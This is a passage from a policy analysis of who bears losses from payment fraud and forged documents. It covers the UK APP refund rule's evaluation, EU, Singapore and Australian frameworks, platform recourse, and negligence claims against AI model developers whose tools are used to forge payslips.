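The gain to the country is the £73m fall in fraud. That £39m does not add to it, because a refund only moves money from a provider to a victim. Providers spent an extra £44m to £56m a year, mostly on detection and prevention and the rest on handling claims, reporting and compliance. Subtracting that from £73m leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m.

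Two adjustments make the result less favourable. The first adds scams that victims had not yet reported. If these fell in the same proportion, they would be worth another £18m a year. The second accounts for fraud that may have moved abroad. Losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025, after being fairly stable since 2020. If the rule caused that entire £39m increase, the net benefit would be between minus £4m and £8m.

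| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in measured fraud | £73m | £73m |
| Extra spending by providers | −£56m | −£44m |
| Net benefit | £17m | £29m |
| Likely fall in scams not yet reported | £18m | £18m |
| Rise in fraud sent abroad, if all due to the rule | −£39m | −£39m |
| Adjusted net benefit | −£4m | £8m |

Frontier Economics believes even the adjusted figure is too low. Both versions assume that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule, but online payments and AI tools would probably have increased it. Both also leave out distress, although Frontier Economics estimates that the rule spares about 29,600 people a year lasting emotional harm from a scam.

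But the totals also leave out the cost to honest customers when a provider questions, delays or blocks a genuine payment. Before the rule began, the regulator estimated this cost at £6m to £25m a year. Deducting it would give a range of minus £8m to £23m for the main estimate and minus £29m to £2m for the adjusted one. The figures for providers' costs are also rough, because Frontier Economics scaled them up from the answers of 17 firms, which found it hard to separate spending caused by the rule from what they would have spent anyway.

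Losses to scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges rose by £94m, from about £59m in 2023 to £153m in 2025, a larger increase in pounds than the increase abroad. These losses need no separate deduction from the 21% fall, because most providers had already included them in the data behind it. The growth in these losses began before the rule, so the rule can explain only part of it.

Firms varied widely around the average. One provider's annual refund bill fell by £14m, while another's rose by £18m, and for one firm the increase equalled 2.6% of revenue. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that providers had left the market because of the rule, but one year is too short to show whether the rule discourages new providers.

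### Whether customers became less careful

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds had created moral hazard. Providers rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and only 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. Some critics had predicted moral hazard, and Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, repeats the warning in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'*.

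More recent data from the Payment Systems Regulator are consistent with this. Over 18 months, providers rejected 3% of claims because of a lack of care by the customer, and in the first quarter of 2026 the share was 2%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A rejection shows that a provider thought it could justify refusing a claim, and several providers told Frontier Economics they found the standard hard to apply even to customers they considered careless. One firm used the standard to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. This gap probably reflects the firms' policies more than their customers' behaviour. A few providers also suspected that false claims had increased, but could not prove it.

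A better reason to doubt that the rule has made people careless so far is that most have not heard of it. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that it existed, and only half of scam victims sought a refund. The first year is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave if the rule became as familiar as refunds for stolen bank cards.

Customers would still have some reasons to be careful under the rule. A scam takes up the victim's time and causes distress, the refund may take weeks, and the excess can wipe out a small claim. But when a family is about to send £20,000 to a forger, a £100 excess gives them very little reason to ring the builder first. The risk of losing the whole sum for gross negligence is a stronger deterrent, if the customer knows about it.

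### Why the banks report rising losses

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, is more pessimistic. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports its figures for the first half of 2026: APP losses were £316m, up 22% on a year earlier, and cases rose by 25% to 138,345. UK Finance's *Moving fraud prevention upstream* puts APP losses for the first half of 2025 at £257.5m. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), Ruth Ray, its managing director of economic crime, accepts that the refund rule has helped victims but argues that it is not stopping the fraud.

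The figures differ partly because Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank decided the claim. If somebody paid into a fake investment in March 2024 and got the bank's decision in September 2025, Frontier Economics would date the loss before the rule and UK Finance would date it after. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, according to Refundee, a firm that represents victims. When Frontier Economics dated its own data by claim and left out investment scams, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

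UK Finance's figures also cover more kinds of payment, including transfers abroad and payments by larger companies, so some of the growth is in fraud that the rule was not meant to reduce. Which? highlights sharp increases in fraud involving transfers abroad and transfers within the same bank.

These differences explain the apparent conflict over 2025 better than they explain the rise in 2026. Someone who took 18 months to notice a fraud and reported it in spring 2026 would have paid in autumn 2024, when the rule was starting. Delayed reporting is also unlikely to explain a 25% increase in cases, because about 69% of the cases were purchase scams, and most victims of those find out fairly quickly, when the goods fail to arrive.

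The regulator's data, which leave out foreign payments and larger companies, also show an increase. Providers refunded £72.6m in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began, compared with an average of £59m in the previous three quarters. They refunded 89% of losses, close to the usual share, so the increase came mostly from larger losses. Frontier Economics' data stop in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the fall in fraud lasted. The two sets of figures are consistent with a rule that cut fraud in its first year but did not stop it growing again, and also with one that is still keeping fraud lower than it would otherwise be.

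UK Finance put losses in the first six months of 2026 at £316m. By coincidence, the regulator's total for refunds in the 18 months from October 2024 to March 2026 is also £316m. The totals cover different periods, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of losses refunded, which is far below 100%.

### Three refund rates

Officials and banks quote refund rates of 65%, 88% and 97% for the same scheme. The rates differ mainly in which losses they leave out.

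| Rate | Who gives it | What the refunds are a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Frontier Economics, for January to September 2025 | All confirmed APP losses, including many that the rule excludes |
| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator, for October 2024 to March 2026 | Losses on claims that providers accepted as reimbursable |
| 97% | Payment Systems Regulator, in its response to the evaluation | Claims within the rule, with no published calculation |

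An example shows how all three could be right. Suppose victims lose £100, and £26 of it falls outside the mandatory refund, for example because it went to cryptocurrency exchanges or to accounts the victims controlled. Providers accept the other £74 as reimbursable and refund £65 of it. They have then refunded 65% of all losses and 88% of reimbursable losses.

Part of the remaining £9 falls under the excess or above the cap, so providers do not have to pay it even on a valid claim. If this part comes to £7, the providers owed only £67, and £65 is 97% of that. The £7 is a guess, since the regulator does not explain its 97% figure, but the excess and the cap could account for roughly that much. Refunds of £316m at a rate of 88% imply about £359m of reimbursable losses, spread over 301,500 claims. A full £100 excess on every claim would come to about £30m, or 8% of those losses, and losses above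 the cap are less than 5%.

Frontier Economics' 65% is the most useful rate for judging how well Britain protects victims of this fraud, and the 88% is the most useful for judging how much victims with valid claims get back. UK Finance's rate for the first half of 2026 was also 65% (£205.7m of £316m), but the match is a coincidence because UK Finance also counts foreign payments and larger companies.

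A provider's own refund rate matters more to a victim than the average. Frontier Economics found that after the rule took effect, providers refunded between 21% and 94% of losses. Some of the gap comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers lose money through cryptocurrency exchanges. The rest comes from differences in how they apply the rule.

### Changes under consultation

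The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to consult on changes in December 2026, announce its decisions in May 2027 and bring them into force within the following six months. The consultation is due to cover claims that take longer than 35 business days and supposed investment returns that fraudsters pay victims to win their trust. The regulator may also issue clearer guidance on the standard of caution, civil disputes and payments between a customer's own accounts, which would address some of the differences between providers.

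The regulator is also considering the 13-month time limit. If Refundee's 18-month average is right, a typical victim of an investment scam would lose the right to a refund before discovering the fraud. Refundee's clients may be slower than most to notice, since people with simple claims are less likely to need a representative. Frontier Economics could not measure the limit's effect because its data covered only the rule's first 12 months, before the limit could exclude anyone.

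The announced topics do not include payments by AI agents. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary for the security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying. The current definition requires the fraudster to deceive or manipulate a consumer into making the transfer. If the family's AI assistant reads the forged invoice and pays it without asking them, the forger has arguably deceived only the software, and the family's right to a refund is uncertain.

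### What would carry over to forged documents

The most useful part of the rule to copy would be the requirement that receiving providers pay half of each refund. Before October 2024, a provider generally lost nothing when a fraudster used one of its accounts to collect money, just as a bank loses nothing when someone forges its statements. After the requirement took effect, many receiving providers bought or built tools to spot suspicious accounts. One that had signed the old code told Frontier Economics that it would not have made major changes to its controls on such accounts during another large project without the rule. The earlier example of signed bank statements assumed that issuers would act if they had to pay, and the payment data make that assumption more plausible.

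Imposing the same charge on document issuers would be harder to justify. A receiving provider gave the fraudster an account and could have closed it, but a bank whose statement someone has imitated may never have dealt with the forger.

Confirmation of Payee may be a better model for document issuers than mandatory refunds. Before a payment is made, the bank that holds the receiving account checks whether the name given matches the account. The service now covers about 99% of Faster Payments because the regulator required more and more providers to join. With the applicant's permission, a similar service could tell a lender whether a bank statement matched the bank's records. Issuers might be slow to build it voluntarily. Payment providers told Frontier Economics that sharing fraud data is worthwhile only when most firms take part, costs small firms more relative to the benefit, and has stalled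 without anyone to organise it.

The rule also avoids disputes over how convincing the forgery was. Unless the family that paid the forged invoice was grossly negligent, it gets its money back whether the logo was perfect or slightly wrong. Under negligence law, however, victims bear more of the loss as forgeries improve.

The 50:50 split would be much harder to apply to forged documents. Every Faster Payment passes through two identifiable regulated firms and leaves a record of the amount, the time and the accounts, so the victim's provider knows immediately whom to bill for half. A forged payslip may pass through a broker, a website that collects documents and a verification firm before it reaches the lender. Usually none of them knows who made it or with which model, and the employer named on it never took part, so no one could send out the bills within five days.

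The split could work when a forged document leads to a payment. Suppose a lender sends a £5,000 loan to an account opened in a false name. If the law made the receiving bank bear half the loss, the bank would have more reason to check who was opening its accounts. The lender would still have some reason to check too. In the earlier loan example, its £8 check prevented £35 of losses per application, so the check would still save it £17.50 if it bore only half. The split makes little sense if a borrower uses her own name and account and lies only about her salary, because the receiving bank has identified her correctly and she still owes the debt.

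Proving the loss would also be harder. A victim of payment fraud has lost the amount that left the account. A lender would have to show that the payslip was false and that it would not have made the loan without it. The default itself would not be enough proof, because an honest borrower who loses her job can default too. If lenders could recover half of any loan that rested on a forged document, some would look for forgeries in every bad debt. Before any money was paid, a scheme would need the issuer to confirm that the document was false.

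Finally, a refund helps only people who have sent money. Someone whose name a forger used has made no payment to reclaim, and neither has an applicant whose genuine statement a lender rejected. The pressure to avoid refunds could make things worse for the applicant. A bank that stops a genuine payment can ring the customer and release it the same day, but a lender that rejects a genuine payslip has less reason to call, because it can lend the money to somebody else.

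## Splitting the loss between banks, platforms and customers

British payment providers refund most victims of APP fraud, even when the providers did nothing wrong. In the European Union, Singapore and Australia, a bank, telecoms company or online platform usually pays only if it failed in a duty, and otherwise the customer bears the loss. The EU's new rules add an automatic refund for one kind of fraud and let banks recover some refunds from platforms.

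The EU payments regulation is not yet law. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to none on 29 October, according to the Council voting results that Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

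Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its rules on checking payees' names will apply after 27 months. If the EU publishes it in late January 2027, the new refunds will start around November 2028.

### When the fraudster poses as the bank

The automatic refund is in Article 59 of the agreed text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A consumer can claim the full amount of a payment if all of these conditions hold:

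- A fraudster manipulated the consumer by pretending to be the consumer's own payment provider.
- The fraudster used "communication channels attributed to" that provider.
- The manipulation led to the payment.
- The consumer told the provider without undue delay after discovering the fraud, and reported it to the police.

The provider has 15 business days after receiving the notice and the police report to pay or to justify a refusal. It can refuse only if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Before deciding, it must invite the consumer to explain what happened, and it cannot treat the consumer's silence as proof. Unlike the British rule, Article 59 has no excess and no maximum. Consumers have up to 18 months after the payment to claim, compared with 13 in Britain.

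The family that paid £20,000 on a forged builder's invoice would get nothing under this article, because the forger posed as a builder. If the forger had instead called from what looked like the bank's number and told them to move the money to a "safe" account, the bank would owe them all of it. The loss is the same in both cases, and the family may have been equally careful.

The explanatory part of the European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) justifies this limit on the grounds that refunding every fraud would cost providers too much and might make customers less vigilant. Lawmakers also thought providers have more means than consumers to stop the misuse of their own channels. That is truer of a bank's website than of its phone number, which a fraudster can imitate over a network the bank does not run.

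Article 59 depends on the channel a message appears to come from, so better forgeries do little to bring a case within it. The explanatory text gives the provider's email address, telephone number, website and app as examples, and a cloned website counts. A clumsy message that appears to come from the bank's own email address qualifies, while a perfect AI-made letter with the bank's logo probably does not if it comes from an unrelated address.

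The article will therefore move only part of the loss. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that customers in Ireland bore €84m, about three-quarters, of the €112.7m lost to payment fraud in 2025. Only some of that €84m involved fraudsters posing as banks.

### When a bank skipped a check

Victims not covered by Article 59 can still get their money back if a provider failed in one of several duties. These other grounds for a refund matter more for forged invoices.

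| Ground for a refund | What must have gone wrong | Who has the burden of proof | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of the provider (Article 59) | Nothing on the provider's part | Provider, to show fraud or gross negligence | Customer's fraud or gross negligence |
| Name check (Article 57) | A provider failed to check the payee's name properly, and the payment went wrong as a result | Not stated in the article | Not stated in the article |
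| Ignored suspicion (Article 65) | The sending provider had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment | Provider, to show it met the duty | Customer's fraud |
| Monitoring (Article 83) | The sending provider cannot show that both providers monitored the payment for fraud | Provider, to show it met the duty | Customer's fraud |

If the family types the builder's name but the account belongs to somebody else, their bank must warn them. If it does not, it owes them the £20,000, which it can recover from the receiving bank if that bank caused the failure. If their bank warns them and they pay anyway, they get nothing under this article.

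The article protects any "payer", not only consumers, so it could help the company with 40 staff that the British rule leaves out. But businesses that send payments in bulk can opt out of the check, or agree that the bank will run it after they have authorised the payments.

The name check also depends on an earlier document check. If the forger used a fake passport to open an account in the builder's name, the receiving bank will confirm a match, and the sending bank will have done its duty. The family would then need to show some other failure.

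The monitoring duty requires a bank to look for fraud, but not necessarily to find it. A bank whose software checked the £20,000 payment and raised no alarm can produce the record and avoid reimbursing the victim. The victim's one large advantage is that the bank must provide the evidence, because a customer could never discover alone whether the receiving bank's software was running that afternoon.

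Article 65 may discourage banks from using sensitive monitoring software. A bank owes a refund whenever it ignores grounds for suspicion, and sensitive software will give it such grounds more often than crude software. The European Banking Authority is to draft minimum standards for monitoring, which should limit this effect if they are demanding enough.

The text is also meant to protect honest customers from needless blocks. Neither an unusual payment nor a failed name check is by itself a reason to suspect fraud. The receiving bank has to send money back only when the reasons for suspicion are "clear and incontrovertible". Lawmakers chose that higher threshold to discourage banks from dropping customers who look risky.

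### Who holds the money during the argument

It matters both who must prove carelessness and who has the money until that is settled. The EU is about to change who has the money during that time for unauthorised payments, which a fraudster makes without the customer's consent.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) explains the current rule. A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster took about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day unless it reasonably suspected her of fraud and reported that suspicion to the authorities. After refunding her, the bank could sue her for the money if it could prove gross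 negligence.

Under Article 56 of the new regulation, a bank that has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence can investigate for up to 15 business days and then refuse a refund. It still has to support its accusation with evidence, but the customer now has to start the dispute. Few banks or customers would go to court over €700, so when the loss is small and the bank can keep the money during the dispute, the customer will often bear the loss.

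### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, guidelines from its financial and telecoms regulators, took effect on 16 December 2024. It gives banks and telecoms companies short lists of specific duties and puts them in a fixed order.

The bank comes first, because it looks after the customer's money. Its duties include:

- delaying high-risk changes to an account for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token
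- sending alerts in real time for those changes and for outgoing payments
- offering a way to report fraud and freeze the account at any hour
- blocking or holding payments that rapidly drain a large account

If the bank failed in a duty, it bears the whole loss. If it did not, investigators check whether the telecoms company met its duties to block texts that carry a sender's name but come from unauthorised sources, and to filter out known malicious links. If the telecoms company failed in either duty, it bears the whole loss. If both companies met their duties under the framework, the customer bears the loss but can still complain to a dispute centre or go to court.

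Suppose a customer with S$80,000 in her account gets a text that seems to come from the post office, enters her bank details on a fake page and loses S$60,000 within a day. Banks have a duty to stop rapid draining when an account holds at least S$50,000 and more than half the balance leaves within 24 hours. If the bank let the money go without holding the payment or getting her confirmation, it owes her the S$60,000. The duty would not have applied if she had started with S$40,000 and lost S$30,000.

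Such exact thresholds make claims easy to settle, because the bank's records show whether it complied. But a fraudster who knows the thresholds can avoid them by taking 49% today and the rest later, or by targeting smaller accounts. The framework gives a bank little reason to stop a theft that falls just outside the list.

The fixed order gives telecoms companies less reason to be careful. A telecoms company that carried a fake text pays nothing if the bank also failed. If banks failed in a fifth of cases, a careless telecoms company would escape a fifth of the losses it helped to cause. Splitting the loss when both failed would avoid this, but claims would take longer to settle.

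The framework covers only phishing, in which a fraudster impersonates a legitimate organisation, tricks the customer into entering account details on a fake website or app, and uses them to take the money. It leaves out every scam in which the customer knowingly sends a payment. The family with the forged builder's invoice could not use it, however badly their bank had behaved, and neither could the victim of a fake investment. The framework also assigns no share of the loss to online platforms.

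### Australia's general duties

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, covers many more scams and sets much less precise duties. Firms in regulated sectors must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and respond to scams. They must also report information about scams to the regulator and have policies for managing the risk. Codes for each sector can add specific requirements.

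The framework binds a firm only after the government designates its sector. For the first round, the government chose banks, telecoms companies, and providers of social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. Its draft instruments of November 2025 were meant to take effect from 1 July 2026, with the codes to follow.

For the most serious breaches, a court can impose a penalty of up to about A$52.7m (at the rates in force when the Act passed), three times the benefit gained, or 30% of the firm's turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest. The maximum is lower for failures of governance or reporting. The state keeps the penalties, and victims have to seek compensation separately.

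A victim first complains to the firm. If that fails, the victim can sue for damages or go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, a free ombudsman service that will hear complaints against all the designated sectors. In each case, the outcome depends on whether the firm broke its duties. A court can divide the loss between several firms according to their responsibility. If a victim loses A$40,000 through an advertisement for a fake investment, the court might hold the platform responsible for A$16,000 and the bank for A$12,000, and leave the remaining A$12,000 with the victim.

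This approach reflects what each party could have prevented better than Singapore's rule does, but working out the shares costs much more. Consumer groups wanted automatic refunds on the British model, partly because victims cannot see what a bank or platform did internally. Few people would pursue two or three companies over the few hundred pounds lost in a typical purchase scam. For small scams, penalties are therefore likely to change firms' behaviour more than compensation does.

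The framework also protects firms that block something by mistake. A firm that acts in good faith on information about a scam can disrupt the activity for up to 28 days while it investigates, without owing compensation, if its response is proportionate. This removes a reason to leave scams running, but an honest trader bears the cost of a mistaken block. The fixed payment for false accusations discussed earlier would shift that cost to the firm, which would give it a reason to leave suspected scams running.

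### The case for charging platforms

UK Finance traces 69% of APP fraud cases in Britain to online platforms, but only 30% of the money lost. Based on those shares, scams that begin online cost their victims on average about a fifth as much as other scams, many of which start with a phone call or text.

A good argument for charging platforms is that removing one scam advertisement protects everybody who would have seen it, whereas a bank has to stop scam payments one at a time. Platforms also earn money from scam advertisements, just as a receiving bank may earn money from a fraudster's account. If they pay nothing towards the losses, they have too little reason to turn that business away.

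The amount of money lost is a weaker argument for charging platforms. Even if platforms repaid all the losses from scams that begin with them, 70% of the total would still fall on banks, telecoms companies and customers. The British data support a contribution from platforms, but not the claim that this would pay for most refunds.

Article 78 of the EU payments regulation would make some platforms repay banks for refunds to defrauded customers. It applies to any hosting service, meaning a business that stores content for its users, such as a social network or a web host. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content, a host is not liable for illegal content if it did not know about it or removed it quickly after finding out. A host that loses this protection would have to repay the bank if the content led to the fraud.

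A host usually learns of fraudulent content from a report, and the regulation requires banks to report such content without undue delay. But even without a report, a host can lose its protection if it knew facts from which a careful business would have recognised the fraud.

Suppose a fraudster puts up a copy of a bank's website. Three customers lose €2,000 each before the bank reports the site, and ten more lose the same amount over the next two weeks because the host ignores the report. The bank refunds all €26,000 and can claim €20,000 from the host, minus any losses from the short time the host would have needed to act. The bank bears the first €6,000. This gives the host a strong reason to act on reports promptly and the bank a reason to send them, but it gives the host little new reason to look for fake sites itself.

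The text does not specify who must prove that the host knew or that the content led to the payment. In practice, the bank will need at least a copy of its report and a customer who remembers the page.

The larger limit is that a bank can recover from a platform only what it paid under Articles 56 and 59, which cover unauthorised payments and impersonation of the bank. Most purchase scams involve neither. If somebody pays for a sofa advertised on a social network and it never arrives, the bank usually owes no refund and so has nothing to recover. The platform then pays nothing, even if it ignored 50 reports about the seller. Purchase scams make up most of the British online cases, and they would mostly fall outside the EU's recourse rule. The rule also excludes refunds that a bank owes because it failed to monitor a payment.

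Platforms have several objections to paying more. They see neither the payment nor the delivery, so a fake sofa advertisement looks like a real one. Many scams also move from a platform to a phone call or another app before any money changes hands, so where a scam began is a poor guide to who could have stopped it. The figures on where scams begin come from the banks' trade association, whose members would gain if platforms paid. Platforms might also remove honest sellers if they risked paying for every scam.

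These objections are stronger for ordinary listings than for paid advertisements. A platform that sells an advertisement takes payment from a customer and can ask who that customer is before the advertisement appears. The EU text partly reflects this distinction. The largest platforms and search engines must ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for an authorisation number or similar proof, refuse those who do not supply it, and make their best efforts to check it, for example against official registers. Like the name check for payments, this relies on a record that a forger does not control. But a platform that skips the check does not automatically owe the victim compensation.

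The objection to looking for scams in advance also has a legal basis. EU law does not allow a general requirement that hosts monitor everything they store, and the regulation repeats that limit. The European Commission can still act against the largest platforms if they manage the risk badly. In December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). Such action can change a platform's behaviour, but it does not repay victims or their banks.

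### Applying the same trigger to a model developer

The rule that lets a bank recover losses from a host would be hard to extend to a lender seeking to recover from a model developer, because it depends on there being content to report and remove. Suppose an applicant asks an image model for a payslip, downloads it and emails it to the lender. A report under the Digital Services Act has to identify where the content is, but the payslip was never on a public page. It exists only on the applicant's computer, in two email accounts and perhaps in the applicant's private history with the AI service.

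Even if that history counted as hosting, deleting the image from it would not help the lender, which already has a copy. The lender may also discover the forgery only when the borrower stops paying, months after the loan. Removing a scam advertisement protects people who would have seen it later, but deleting a forged payslip does not protect the next lender, which will receive a newly generated one.

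The trigger works better for forgery tools that are offered publicly. A website that sells editable bank statements has an address that can be reported, and so does a chatbot that someone has set up to make payslips and shared with other users. A host that kept either online after a report would be in much the same position as one that ignored a fake bank website. Article 78 would still not help the lender, because it reimburses payment providers only for refunds, but a legislature could extend it to cover lenders' bad loans.

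For payslips made in private, a lender could report a user or a weakness instead of a file. It might tell the developer that one account had made 40 payslips, or that the developer's model copied a particular bank's statements perfectly. The developer could then close the account or block those requests. However, the lender would first have to know which model the forger used, and it usually would not unless the file had a provenance mark.

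It is also unclear what the developer would have to know to be liable. If it had to know about the particular forged payslip, it would almost never pay. If it only had to know that people use its model to forge payslips, almost every large developer would already meet that test, and liability would depend on whether its safeguards were good enough.

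## Suing model developers for negligence

A court could judge a developer's safeguards under existing negligence law. Suppose a forger uses an image model to make a bank statement, sends it to a lender and disappears with a £5,000 loan. To recover the money from the developer, the lender would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. The prominent lawsuits against AI developers in 2025 and 2026 concern harms other than forged documents, such as a teenager's death and sexual images. The lender's claim would probably raise a new question, which a court would have to answer from older cases about banks, tape recorders and guns.

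### A duty to strangers

English law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but it makes an exception for people who control the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervising officers and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers were in charge of the offenders.

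The lender could argue that a developer has similar control over its users, since it can refuse a request or close an account. But banks can also close accounts, and courts have not found that enough to create a duty to strangers. In a 2025 case between Santander and CCP Graduate School, which Lui and Miglionico discuss in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, the High Court accepted that a bank might foresee harm to strangers once it knew that fraudsters were using one of its accounts, but held that its relationship with those strangers was not close enough to create a duty. A lender's claim against a developer could fail for the same reason, even if the lender had warned the developer about a particular account.

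Courts have also been reluctant to hold toolmakers liable for misuse of their products. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies sued the maker of a machine that copied cassettes at double speed. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had no duty to stop its customers from infringing copyright. In *Hamilton v Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gunmakers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns.

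The lender's best answer is that a developer that runs a model on its own servers handles every request, whereas Amstrad and Beretta lost control of their products when they sold them. That difference is real, but a court would have to go some way beyond the decided cases to hold the developer liable on that basis.

### Careless safeguards

If the developer owes a duty, a court would then decide whether it took reasonable care. In the earlier loan example, the safeguard cost £40,000 and prevented £100,000 of fraud, so leaving it out would be careless under Judge Hand's formula. But a safeguard also blocks some lawful requests, for example from film-makers who need props or programmers who need test files. If it blocked 30,000 of these a year, each worth £2 to the user, the £60,000 gain would disappear. A narrower safeguard would do better if it blocked copies of a named bank's statement with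 a balance of the user's choice, which few people have a lawful reason to make, but allowed blank invoices, which many people need for lawful purposes.

One forged statement does not prove that a developer was careless, because no safeguard stops everything. A court would probably look at what other developers do, how the developer tested its model before release, and how it responded to reports of misuse. Lui and Miglionico would expect developers to have testers deliberately try to misuse the model, give outside auditors access, use watermarks, and check for consent before software processes an identifiable person's face or voice. A consent check would do little to prevent forged payslips, which don't contain faces or voices.

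They go further and call a failure to use digital forensic techniques gross negligence, while accepting that users can get around safeguards. That seems too strict. Leaving out a precaution that often fails will sometimes be careless, but it's hard to see why it should always be gross negligence.

### The forger's own crime

The developer could argue that the forger's decision to commit fraud, and not its own carelessness, caused the loss. Courts usually reject this argument if the crime is what the neglected precaution was meant to prevent. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked. A thief took the owner's jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. Similarly, a developer could hardly call forgery unforeseeable if its safeguard was meant to prevent it. But the decorator had a contract with the householder,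 so the case helps the lender only if the lender has already established that the developer owed it a duty of care.

As in cheque law, the lender's own carelessness, such as skipping its usual check, would reduce what it recovers.

### Losing only money

A careless developer may still escape liability because the lender's loss is purely economic. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen cut a power cable, which stopped a factory's furnace. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £768 for the damaged metal and the profit lost on it, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from later batches.

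Judges restrict such claims partly because one careless act can cost many people money. In the classic case, *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that auditors carelessly certified. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to expose the auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Those auditors had at least vouched for the document, which a model developer never does. Judges also reason that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance.

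These reasons only partly fit forgery. Each forged statement has an identifiable victim and a definite loss, unlike a power cut that affects a whole district. But a developer cannot predict the number or size of the loans its users will obtain. Lenders can also allow for fraud in their interest rates, though a landlord with one flat has less room to absorb such losses.

Some exceptions might help:

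- **Taking responsibility for information.** Under *Hedley Byrne*, a developer could be liable if it offered a public tool for recognising its model's images and the tool wrongly cleared a fake. A sensible developer would add a disclaimer.
- **An identifiable group of victims.** In *People Express v Consolidated Rail* (1985), New Jersey's highest court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical leak forced it to leave its terminal. Lenders might argue that they are a similarly predictable group. Most states are stricter, and in 2019 California's highest court rejected claims by businesses that lost trade after a large gas leak.
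- **Knowing participation in fraud.** The restriction does not protect someone who helps a fraudster on purpose, such as a website that sells payslips for deceiving lenders. An ordinary developer is in a different position. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their generally available services.

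### Finding the model that made the document

The lender must also prove that this developer's model made the statement. Templates still outnumber AI-made documents among the fakes that Inscribe catches, so without other evidence, the chance that AI made a given fake is only between a quarter and a third. Civil courts require a probability above one half. Even a reliable AI detector may not identify which model made the statement.

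A provenance mark could help a lender trace a forged document to the developer whose model made it. But a screenshot drops any signed data attached to a file, and a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark. Basing liability on marks would also discourage developers from adding them, because if one developer marked its images and its rival did not, lenders could trace and sue only the first. The law could avoid this by requiring marks from all developers or by reducing the liability of those that add them. The AI Labeling Act, an American bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), takes the first approach. It would require machine-readable labels and ban products designed to remove them, but deceived lenders could not sue under it. Only public authorities and some AI companies could.

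Developers' records can also provide evidence. A developer that keeps the images its model makes can search them for the forged statement. Under a 1973 ruling in *Norwich Pharmacal*, English courts can order a company that was innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Such an order gives the lender a name without making the developer pay for the loan. But the records also contain honest users' private conversations, which is a reason not to keep them for long. The People-First Chatbot Act, another bill that Steptoe lists, would generally stop American chatbot providers from keeping chat logs for more than five years.

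If nobody can identify the model, a court could divide the loss among developers. California's highest court did this for drug companies in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell, years later, which company had made it. Each company had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the doses their mothers took.

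This market-share liability fits DES better than forged documents, because the DES companies had made the same drug, while AI developers differ in how carefully they prevent forgery. For similar reasons, the court in *Hamilton v Beretta* refused to apply the rule to guns. Market-share liability would also weaken the incentive to be careful. A developer with 30% of the market would save only £30,000 by installing the £40,000 safeguard in the loan example, and its competitors would save the other £70,000. Letting developers use their records to show that a fake was not theirs would restore some of that incentive and encourage them to keep records.

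### Charging only for the added harm

A forger whose request is refused can often use another tool or buy a template, so the lender must show that better safeguards would probably have prevented this particular loss. This all-or-nothing test can produce the wrong total damages. Suppose the developer's model made 50 of the 100 forged statements in the loan example, and each caused a £5,000 loss.

| Rule | Safeguard would have stopped 20 of the 50 | Safeguard would have stopped 30 of the 50 |
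|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by leaving it out | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Developer pays if prevention was more likely than not | £0 | £250,000 |
| Developer pays in proportion to the chance of prevention | £100,000 | £150,000 |

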